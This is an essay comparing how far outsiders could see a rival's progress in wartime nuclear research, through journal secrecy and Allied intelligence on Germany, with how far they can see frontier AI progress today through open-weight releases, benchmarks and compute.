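# How visible a rival's progress is: wartime nuclear physics and frontier AI compared

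## What there is to see in a rival's program

The United States and Britain started work on an atomic bomb largely because their scientists feared that Germany was building one. The fear peaked in mid-1942. That June the physicist Arthur Compton, who headed the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence from Germany to support this forecast. Germany's wartime fission research got as far as small reactor experiments but never became an effort to produce a bomb.

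Someone in Washington who wonders in December 2026 how good Chinese AI has become can test a Chinese model directly. In early November the Beijing company Moonshot AI put its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the public website Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it and choose their own tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places it about three months behind the American frontier. But that person in Washington cannot try the model Moonshot is working on now or count most of the company's chips, and has to guess at its plans.

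Some aspects of a rival's progress that were hidden during the war are visible today, while others are still hidden. To tell which are which, we need to know what a nuclear or AI program consists of, because an outsider can look only for its ingredients and its products.

### What a bomb program needed

In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and a few more neutrons. If those neutrons split more than one further nucleus on average, the process sustains itself and grows exponentially, which physicists call a chain reaction. A bomb needs a chain reaction because splitting one nucleus releases very little energy. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts a useful number of splits at more than 10²⁰.

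Ordinary uranium can't be used to make a bomb, because nearly all of it is uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with a different weight) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. One way to make a bomb is therefore to enrich the uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight, repeating the process many times. Isotope separation took about 60 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb effort of 1942 to 1945.

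The other bomb material is plutonium, an element heavier than uranium. A nuclear reactor makes it from uranium-238 during a controlled chain reaction. Natural uranium sustains such a reaction only with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to cause further splits. The two serious candidates were very pure graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen. A heavy-water reactor could run on a tonne or two of uranium, against about 50 tonnes with graphite, but hardly anyone produced heavy water, and the world's main plant was in Norway. Chemists then had to extract the plutonium, which was much easier than separating isotopes, and engineers had to find a way to crush it inward fast enough that it exploded instead of fizzling. Compton had named both bomb materials in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, before the 1942 memo, and at that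 point hardly expected bombs before 1945.

A bomb program becomes easy to tell apart from laboratory research only when someone starts to build the plants. By Ord's figures, all the scientific work came to 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while construction took about two-thirds. The project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and its reactors used some 2,000 tonnes of graphite. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, records that in November 1939 the government's first committee on uranium recommended buying just 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide to take measurements. A foreign agent who saw this list would have learned very little, because a laboratory curious about fission and a government set on a bomb would have wanted much the same materials.

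### What a frontier AI program needs

An AI model of the kind discussed here is, in effect, an enormous formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them and uses about 104 billion at a time. Training sets these numbers. In the first and usually largest stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text and other data. In later stages, it attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so a model can lose that status as better ones appear.

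The ingredients of a frontier AI program are researchers, methods, data, chips and electric power. "Compute" is the processing power available to a developer for training and running models. Chips vary widely, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. According to the Chinese developer MiniMax's technical announcement of its model M4, a Huawei chip on which M4 runs has half the memory capacity of Nvidia's GB300 and 13 percent of its compute.

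These ingredients can partly substitute for one another. MiniMax describes memory on the chips as a main constraint, and it made up for missing hardware with better methods. Its engineers redesigned the part of the model that keeps track of a long text so that it needed a quarter of the memory per word or word fragment, and they moved most of what remained onto ordinary storage drives. According to Moonshot's announcement, the company built Kimi K3.1 Pro on its predecessor, Kimi K3, by using far more compute in the later stages of training, without pre-training a new model from scratch. An observer watching for a bigger model or a single giant training run could have missed this progress. A good deal of compute also goes to work outside the main run. At MiniMax, reinforcement learning and evaluation use 30 to 40 percent of research and development compute.

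AI progress is easier for an outsider to observe than progress on the bomb in one respect and harder in another. Before July 1945 the Manhattan Project had nothing that anyone could have tested as a weapon, since a half-finished bomb does nothing. AI developers reach the frontier through a series of intermediate models. They can sell all of these and do sell most of them, so outsiders can test those. But a data center's purpose is harder to infer than that of a huge wartime isotope-separation plant, which points fairly clearly to a bomb. The same chips could be training the next frontier model or answering customers' questions with the last one.

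### Open-weight, closed and internal models

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on how its developer has released it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and test. People often call such models open source, but as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains, in AI that phrase mostly means open weights. Developers generally don't disclose how they made the model. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full account of its training data that a strict definition of open source requires. Some open-weight models are also too large for a home computer. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the size of the Kimi K3.1 Pro files as about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 in compressed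 form. That size is no obstacle to a government or a rival company, which are the observers who matter here.

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service. They can send it questions and score the answers, but they cannot look inside it or retrain it, and the developer decides which version they get. An internal model is one that the developer has not released in any form, though the company may use it daily.

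A model can move from one of these categories to another. Kimi K3.1 Pro began as an internal model, became closed in late October when Moonshot started selling access, and became open-weight less than two weeks later. MiniMax's M4 was still closed on December 5, though the company has promised to release the weights once it and outside testers have finished their safety evaluations, according to IT之家, in *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). A successor, M4.1, is in development. The only public information about its performance comes from a MiniMax manager, who expects it to narrow the gap with one of Anthropic's best models but would not promise that it will do better than that. Raschka cautions that the three-month figure is based on release dates, and that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

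Those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In Terminal-Bench, for instance, a model has to complete jobs by typing commands into a computer, and a program written for each job checks the result. Other people can repeat a test like that. Moonshot also publishes results on its own coding benchmark, which it keeps in-house, so readers have to take those results on trust. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into a single index, which makes comparison easy, but two models with the same total can be good at different things.

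*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in the United States as mostly a contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has well over a dozen developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax. The leading American companies largely keep their models closed and the Chinese ones often release weights, but there are exceptions, such as Amazon, which published the weights of its model Ergo on December 1.

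Gul also remarks that Chinese models tend to appear without warning. The oddest case is Meituan, a food-delivery company that entered the field in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. An observer listing Chinese AI laboratories to watch might well have left Meituan out, though anyone could try the model once it was released.

### Resources, capability and intent

An outsider wants to know three things about a rival: its resources, its capability and its intent. Resources are the people, materials, plants, chips and money it has to work with. Capability is what it can do now. Intent is what it has decided to pursue, and with what priority. Soldiers have always counted resources such as an enemy's men and guns, but Houghton (2013), a historian of American atomic intelligence, argues that the atomic bomb made the skill of a nation's scientists and the state of its laboratories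 a key part of judging a threat for the first time. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, urges governments to gather intelligence on both capabilities and intentions before concluding that they are in a race, and warns that software may be harder to verify than older kinds of military technology.

Inferring two of the three from the other one can go wrong, as heavy water shows. When Germany invaded Norway, it captured the heavy-water plant and put it to work for its own physicists. The Allies knew this and thought it important enough to sabotage the plant repeatedly. They were right about the resource, but heavy water goes into a reactor, and a reactor may be a source of power, a scientific instrument or a maker of plutonium. According to Ord, all five of the major powers that worked on fission during the war had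 begun reactor research before they realized that a reactor could produce material for a bomb. As Wellerstein puts it, one might know that the Germans were working on reactors and still not know what they wanted them for.

The heavy water also did not reveal how far the German physicists had got. They had not got very far, and first tried the efficient arrangement of uranium inside a reactor in February 1945, weeks before Allied troops reached them. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, the month of Compton's memo, because advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and the war needed the men and materials elsewhere. Germany had as much uranium and as many physicists after that decision as before it, so these resources did not reveal its government's intent.

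MiniMax is the AI counterpart, with the error in the opposite direction. The company complains of persistent shortages of compute. An analyst who ranked Chinese developers by their chips would presumably have placed it fairly low, yet in early December its M4 model tied with Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. But the shortage is MiniMax's own description, no outsider has published a count of its chips, and a company that sells models gains from a reputation for doing a lot with a little. If the description is roughly right, resources were a poor guide to capability. MiniMax's aims can't be inferred from its chips or its score either. Gul writes that American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the board, while China cares more about practical uses. That may well be true, but a coding model that scores well on Terminal-Bench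 would look the same whichever aim its developer had.

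## How nuclear physics disappeared from the journals, 1939 to 1942

Before the war, anyone could learn how far a foreign laboratory had got in nuclear physics by reading its papers. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium. Ord notes that Hahn published almost immediately, despite misgivings about the Nazi regime. On January 26, 1939 Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi announced the discovery at a conference in Washington, and a timeline from the American Institute of Physics shows groups in Washington, Paris and Berkeley taking up fission research within days. Three years later American and British papers on fission had all but vanished. In the United States this was mostly the work of physicists, while their government took little interest.

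### Szilard's campaign and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. When he heard about fission, he took the idea to Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. This account comes from Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on letters, cables and interviews.

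The most important result to hide was the number of neutrons each fission releases, because a chain reaction depends on it. By mid-March the Columbia physicists had an estimate of about two. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, then asked the editor to delay publication. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had just reported in *Nature* that fission releases some neutrons. Szilard thought secrecy was still worthwhile because nobody had yet published the number.

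On March 31 his circle cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support.

Joliot-Curie's group replied that the plan was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from fission. Those were delayed neutrons, which appear seconds after the split and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* gives a different reason for the refusal, a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. The news report is probably the better explanation, because Weart had the cables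 themselves. The French also had reasons that they left out of the cables. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, the group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and they doubted that everyone would keep a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They also didn't believe that papers passing between four countries would stay out of Germany.

The French went ahead, and on April 22 *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Open publication therefore helped start the German program that Szilard feared. Only the Paris and Columbia groups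 were measuring neutrons per fission at the time, so silence might have delayed the program, but German physicists knew about fission and could have made the measurement themselves.

### Censorship by committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began withholding their work on fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals kept publishing fission research. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to address secrecy, but the only result, in April 1940, was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

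Szilard had already started withholding results. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it yet. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also been measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether graphite could serve as a moderator. Szilard wanted the result kept secret and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, took Szilard's side and Fermi gave way. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce what is now called plutonium, then undiscovered, and that it could undergo fission. Turner also agreed to delay publication.

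The *Physical Review* then published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley in its June 15 issue. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced neptunium, element 93, which is the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. Neither had seen any connection with fission. The letter drew protests from as far away as Britain.

They helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was by then setting up a review committee under the National Research Council. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, and Weart dates it to about the beginning of June. Editors sent Breit any fission paper they had doubts about, and he passed it to a small group of physicists, who decided whether it could be published. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates. The scheme was voluntary, and within weeks it covered all American research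 on fission. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their two papers on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941, and the *Physical Review* printed them in April 1946 (APS News, *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published*, 2024).

The secrecy about plutonium may have achieved little. An article on BioEd Online calls the discovery of plutonium obvious in conception, given that the discovery of neptunium had already been published. According to Ord, German physicists had worked out the idea behind Turner's paper by July 1940, about two months after Turner. They later made neptunium but could not find plutonium because they lacked a strong enough neutron source. The Soviets, who could have used the neptunium paper, noticed it only in 1943, after their spies had drawn attention to plutonium.

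### Did the graphite secret matter?

Graphite is a more serious case, because Germany gave it up and the United States built its reactors with it. Physicists express how readily a material absorbs neutrons as a cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption cross section as 3.0 millibarns (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimeters), which made graphite look very promising. Pegram asked Fermi to keep this number secret.

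In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made their own measurement in Heidelberg. They packed graphite bricks from the Siemens company into a sphere, put a neutron source inside, and measured a diffusion length, L, of about 36 centimeters, which indicates how far neutrons spread before the material absorbs them. The absorption cross section follows from

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms per unit of volume and σₛ is the cross section for scattering, meaning that a neutron bounces off instead of being absorbed. A short diffusion length therefore means strong absorption. Bothe and Jensen got 9.2 millibarns. They burned some of the graphite, found that the impurities left in the ash accounted for 1.7, and put pure carbon at 7.5, give or take 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe concluded that even the best manufactured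 carbon would hardly do.

For decades the usual view was that this mistake kept Germany from building a reactor. *Piles of piles* (2020) still describes the measurement as an error that made the Germans drop graphite and depend on Norwegian heavy water. On the same assumption, Weart writes that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Koester (1980), in *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944*, disagreed, judging the experiment excellent and arguing that Bothe's graphite could even have made a working reactor. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the German reports and ran a computer simulation of the experiment. They found one real mistake, a scattering cross section of 4 barns instead of the modern 4.93. Fermi's calculations had much the same error.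 With the right value, the absorption cross section of the Siemens graphite is 7.7 millibarns, of which carbon itself accounts for only about 3.2. Nearly all the rest came from boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that seven atoms in a million were enough to add that much absorption.

Bothe missed the boron because much of it escapes when graphite burns. Fermi burned a sample of American graphite that same month and was just as puzzled by the missing absorption. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found the boron by April 1941, and the German Army knew about it when it reviewed the uranium research in February 1942. The Army still rejected graphite because it thought purer material was practically impossible to make. The best raw material was petroleum coke, and American supplies had stopped reaching Siemens in January 1940. Coke of any kind was scarce, and the steel industry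 needed it. The Americans solved the purity problem when they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. A test pile using it came very close to a self-sustaining reaction in May 1942, and Fermi achieved one in December.

Park and colleagues make a good case that Germany could not have built a graphite reactor in 1942. They argue that a reactor using the Siemens graphite would have been impractically large. It is harder to say whether publication in 1940 would have changed anything. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German program, had predicted 3 millibarns, so an American measurement of the same value would have cast doubt on Bothe's figure and might have sent the Germans looking for boron sooner, though it would not have given them better coke. Fermi's figure was also less reliable than it looked. Commercial graphite should have absorbed more, and Park and colleagues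 think his low value was almost certainly a mistake. Ord also reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and that nobody who needed it seems to have noticed. All this suggests that the secret mattered a good deal less than Weart supposed.

The secrecy held. In February 1945 the FBI reported a list of questions that Germany had sent to an agent whom the Bureau secretly controlled. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that the first question was where the Americans were producing their heavy water. Whoever wrote it evidently did not know that the American reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, used graphite rather than heavy water.

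### What Flerov inferred from the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. The result was important enough that Flerov had reason to expect foreign physicists to take it up. By 1942 he was an air force lieutenant who read physics journals when he could get them. He found no response to the discovery, and according to the Linda Hall Library he saw that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. In April he wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, and urged the Soviet Union to start its own program. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, but accounts of Flerov himself date the letter to 1942.

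Flerov was right about the Americans, who had decided the previous December to enlarge their uranium work, but wrong about Germany. The German Army had concluded in a February review that the research would not be decisive for the war any time soon, and handed it over to the civilian education ministry. The American program was about to grow enormously, yet it looked the same as the German one to a reader in the Soviet Union.

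According to the Wilson Center, Stalin decided in late 1942 or early 1943 to start a small Soviet program because of pressure from scientists and intelligence reports on the Anglo-American work, so Flerov's letter was not the only cause. But Igor Golovin, a colleague of the program's director, later said that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery had helped convince the Soviets, according to JF Ptak Science Books.

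Flerov had only the absence of papers to go on, but a Soviet reader had been able to learn much more from the journals while they still published nuclear research. In February 1941, Maslov used recent research papers, most of them foreign, to argue for military work on atomic energy in his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941). Those papers gave him physical grounds for thinking that uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction.

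Even that absence was easy to overlook. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* says that German physicists also noticed it and deduced that there was a major American project, but the evidence in Wellerstein suggests otherwise. In August 1945, the British were secretly recording ten captured German scientists when they heard about Hiroshima, and at first most of them refused to believe it. Hahn remarked that British and American journals had carried nothing on fission since January 1940, but he seems to have grasped the significance only in hindsight. The German scientists thought they were ahead of everyone else, so they had little reason to wonder what others were hiding.

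### What German journals still printed

German journals never completely stopped publishing nuclear physics. In 1942, one reported the German production of neptunium. Koester cites a 1942 paper on neutron scattering and absorption that Kurt Diebner, who led one of the main German reactor groups, wrote with two colleagues. Koester also cites two papers from 1944: Bothe and Jensen's graphite measurement, published three years late, and Jensen's study of how carbon, water and heavy water slow neutrons.

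An Allied physicist with access to these journals could have learned who was still doing neutron research and which moderators interested them. The reactor experiments and the Army's review were in secret reports, which Army Ordnance passed only to people who needed them. The Alsos mission recovered 394 of these reports after the fighting. Someone might have guessed from the 1944 articles that no government close to a bomb would allow such data into print. That guess would have been correct but risky to rely on, since Breit's committee also let through papers it thought harmless.

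American journals did not reveal the size of the American effort either. When Breit's committee began its work in mid-1940, the government had set aside $6,000 for uranium research. By November 1941 it had approved sixteen projects costing about $300,000, and within another year it had committed to building factories. The journals published nothing on fission throughout. Smyth adds that hardly any papers were reaching the committee because so many physicists had left for various kinds of war work, so the silence was partly unrelated to the bomb. A careful reader could infer from the missing papers that secret work existed, as outsiders may today when an AI company publishes less, but could not tell how far the work had got.

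## Allied intelligence on the German program, 1941 to 1945

Besides reading journals, the British, and later the Americans, followed German physics through spies, refugees, aerial photographs, samples of river water and finally a unit that traveled with the invading armies. They were looking for a German effort to build a bomb, but none existed.

### What Germany was doing

The German uranium program began in April 1939, when Abraham Esau of the Reich Research Council brought together scientists to explore the new source of energy. The Army took over at the outbreak of war and appointed Kurt Diebner, a physicist with the lowest civil service rank open to an academic, to run it. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites an estimate of 10 million marks for the program's wartime budget, whereas the V-2 rocket cost 2 billion.

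German reactor research kept pace with American work until about the middle of 1942. That spring in Leipzig, Werner Heisenberg and Robert Döpel built a device from uranium and heavy water that multiplied the neutrons fed into it. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago got a similar result with graphite at about the same time, but neither device could sustain a chain reaction. By December Fermi had 350 tonnes of graphite and a self-sustaining reactor. Germany made less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while a single American test reactor of 1943 held 100 tonnes.

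The German program did hardly any work on an explosive. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth tried to enrich uranium, abandoned their first method in the fall of 1941 and turned to centrifuges, which never got beyond the experimental stage. A uranium bomb depends on fast neutrons splitting uranium-235, and nobody in the program studied that. The Army's review of February 1942 drew on 140 secret reports. Its introduction and conclusion praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but Popp and colleagues found no research on it in the technical chapters.

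Germany decided against a bomb in several steps. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the government ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army gave up the program after a review in February 1942. In June, Albert Speer, the munitions minister, became convinced that pursuing an atomic bomb was futile and started the V-2 program instead. After that, industrial production was out of the question, and the physicists continued small reactor experiments under the Research Council.

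Historians still argue about whether these physicists tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the program, thinks it depends on what "try" means, because the Nazi state never made the industrial effort but the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject the claim that the scientists did all they could. In Britain in 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in a few days how a uranium bomb would function, and no German physicist did the same, though several were capable of it. Reed's review *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* (2025), written before the joint article, still described a program that failed because of poor coordination, low priority and limited resources, among other causes. According to the joint article, a bomb program never started. The missing calculation makes that the better description, but a foreign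 spy looking for factories would have found none in either case.

### What the Allies believed, and when

The first people to study the German program carefully were in Britain, and they were not very alarmed. The MAUD Committee, British scientists who met from April 1940 to examine whether a bomb was possible, listed the German scientists any bomb project would need. The British then tracked these scientists through German journals and even university course catalogs, according to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013). Peierls read the German literature from the first years of the war and concluded that there was some atomic research but no crash program. Around late 1941, Klaus Fuchs, who worked with him, examined a German paper on isotope separation. He saw no attempt to apply it to a large plant, but warned that the paper might be a "blind".

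The Americans were much more frightened. When Compton wrote his memo of June 22, 1942, he had rumors but no intelligence. Three weeks earlier Szilard had written to him that the Germans might already have a chain reaction. The German physicist Friedrich Dessauer had told this to one of his sons, who told a friend of Szilard's in Switzerland, who told Szilard. By mid-July Compton was writing of "apparently reliable information" that the Germans had succeeded, and he expected them to drop radioactive material on Allied targets within months.

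Other American estimates were based mostly on the American program. The chemist Harold Urey reasoned that the Germans were no less efficient than the Americans and had a year's head start. An American separation plant would take two years, so the Germans should have one by the summer of 1943. The physicist Eugene Wigner estimated that Germany would have at least one bomb that same summer. Intelligence officers call this mirror-imaging, assuming that an enemy will act as you would. Urey's arithmetic was correct, but he assumed that Germany had decided to build a plant. The German government was deciding not to build one in the same month he wrote his estimate.

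On December 15, 1942, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, told the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff that "almost no real information is available" about the German program, but he guessed that Germany might be six months or a year ahead. Samuel Goudsmit, later the chief scientist of the Alsos mission, remembered that some scientists in Chicago had sent their families to the country because they expected a radioactive attack that Christmas.

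General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, took charge of atomic intelligence in September 1943. By the end of that year the British had concluded that the German program was making no real progress toward a bomb, because they could easily trace Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of industrial work on the scale needed to build one.

Groves replied on January 17, 1944, in a memo to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington. He agreed that the Germans were unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but called the British evidence "indirect and negative". There were repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and its scientists had taken an early interest in the problem. These facts, he wrote, "must be explained away" before the Allies could safely disregard the threat.

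The politicians' language changed over the next few months. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same people that the United States had been in a serious race early in the effort. Bush added that since the heavy bombing of German industry, the Americans were "probably now well ahead". Yet when Allied troops landed in Normandy that month, some American officers carried Geiger counters, and Army doctors had instructions to look for radiation sickness.

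Goudsmit concluded in late November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and would not have one in any reasonable time. Groves was apparently not fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when his teams had seized the German scientists and their materials. In April the teams reached the village of Haigerloch, where Heisenberg's group had assembled its last reactor. According to *The Physicists in the Basement of the High Castle* (Koeth, 2019), the reactor used 664 uranium cubes and came very close to achieving a self-sustaining reaction.

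### Spies, friends and a baseball player

Britain had an agent inside Germany, Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for the scientific publisher Springer. Some accounts claim that he told the British of the German decision as early as 1942, more than a year before they reached their own conclusion. Wellerstein names him as a British source but does not mention any such report. The claim also fits poorly with Britain's commando raids on the Norwegian heavy-water plant in November 1942 and February 1943, and Bush clearly knew nothing of the report in December 1942. Rosbaud may still have sent it, because intelligence services protect their sources even from allies and the British might not have trusted one man's word. But without the message itself or a record of its receipt, the claim is unproven, and the end of 1943 remains the earliest secure date for British confidence.

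Most other human sources knew where the German physicists were but not what they had achieved. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the Manhattan Project, advised Groves's intelligence officer, Robert Furman, to find the specialists a bomb program could hardly do without. Groves's representative in London, Horace Calvert, eventually had recent addresses for most of them. The addresses were reasonable evidence about Germany's priorities, because a government in a hurry for a bomb would probably have kept these specialists together at a few guarded sites.

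In Switzerland the physicist Paul Scherrer, an old friend of Heisenberg's, passed information to Allen Dulles of the OSS, the American wartime spy agency. In the spring of 1944 he reported that scientists were leaving the bombed cities and that a new laboratory was being built near Hechingen in southern Germany. That June, in newly captured Rome, the OSS agent Moe Berg met Gian Carlo Wick, a former student of Heisenberg's. Wick showed him a letter in which Heisenberg mentioned that his laboratory had moved to a "woody region" in the south. Both reports placed the work in the same area, but neither established its purpose. The scientists might have moved to escape air raids, or to build a bomb in a remote place, as the Americans were doing in New Mexico.

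The most eminent witness, Niels Bohr, was misleading. He had talked with Heisenberg in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and he spoke to Furman after reaching the United States in December 1943. Bohr later wrote that Heisenberg had left him with the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Heisenberg remembered the conversation very differently. If Bohr told Furman what he later wrote, Groves was hearing this just as the British were telling him the opposite. Bohr was honest and had spoken with Heisenberg directly, but his impression was two years old and predated Germany's decision on whether to pursue a bomb.

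Late in 1944, the OSS sent Berg on his best-known assignment, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich and judge whether Germany was close to a bomb. Berg, who went armed, had played major-league baseball for fifteen seasons and had since taught himself some quantum theory. He decided that Germany wasn't close. Wellerstein describes the mission as "one man with a gun, going with his gut impression", and doubts that it would have settled anything for Groves. Berg could observe the head of the German effort more closely than any photograph could, but Heisenberg could have given a harmless lecture even if Germany had been close to a bomb.

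### Heavy water, uranium and electricity

The Allies could track materials more easily than ideas. By December 1941 Urey had heard from British sources that the Germans were using heavy hydrogen from Norway to make a substance. Compton thought it could only be for a reactor, and he was right. But the quantities suggested research. Houghton gives the Norwegian plant's estimated output as 120 kilograms a month. The first American heavy-water reactor, which started up in May 1944, needed about 6,300 kilograms, more than four years of output at that rate. It ran at 300 kilowatts. A reactor fueled with natural uranium makes roughly three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so the American reactor would have taken about 77 years to make enough for the Nagasaki bomb. A better-cooled reactor could have run at higher power, and Germany might have built more heavy-water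 plants at home, so the Allies could not treat the Norwegian figure as an upper limit.

The Allies had trouble judging even how well their own sabotage had worked. After Norwegian commandos blew up the concentrating cells at the Vemork heavy-water plant in February 1943, British intelligence estimated that the plant would be out of action for at least two years. A day later, it revised the estimate to twelve months before the plant would be fully effective again. The Germans had repaired it by April.

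The uranium evidence was more alarming. British intelligence knew that Germany had captured a large stock of ore in Belgium in 1940. Calvert's team in London also estimated production at the Joachimsthal mine in Czechoslovakia by measuring the piles of ore in aerial photographs. In September 1944 Gaston André of the Belgian mining company Union Minière told Alsos that more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium had gone to Germany since the occupation began. That is over seventy times the weight of the uranium metal Germany produced during the war. The reports of ample raw material that worried Groves were accurate, but German industry turned very little of it into anything a reactor could use.

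Bush had tried in the summer of 1942 to find the plants themselves. He worked out how much cooling water and electricity a factory for bomb material would need, and looked for matching sites in Germany. By September he had given up, because Germany had plenty of power and a plant could draw on the existing grid without a new power station nearby. Figures in Popp and colleagues show how hard it would have been to find a plant from its electricity use. The electromagnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee used 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours in nearly two years. Germany generated about 85 billion in 1943 alone, so a copy of the plant would have taken a little over 1 percent of the country's supply.

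Radioactivity would have been a better clue, because running reactors produce it and ordinary factories don't. In September 1943, Oppenheimer suggested testing rivers a few miles downstream of suspicious plants. This required people on the ground in Germany, so it had to wait for the invasion. Goudsmit's team used tests of river water in reaching its conclusion in November 1944. The American physicist Luis Alvarez developed a way to search from the air for radioactive xenon, a gas that reactors give off. Aircraft carried his equipment over Germany, and it detected none. A large plutonium reactor would have been hard to hide from such tests, but they would not have detected a uranium separation plant or a reactor still under construction.

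Investigating the German program risked revealing the American one. In late 1942 the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf considered sending someone to question Heisenberg in Zurich, then realized that the questions would reveal why the Americans were asking. They proposed kidnapping him instead, and the military refused. In April 1943 the *New York Times* connected heavy water with atomic weapons after learning of the Norwegian raid, and Urey wrote to science editors across the country to deny that heavy water had any military use.

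### The papers at Strasbourg

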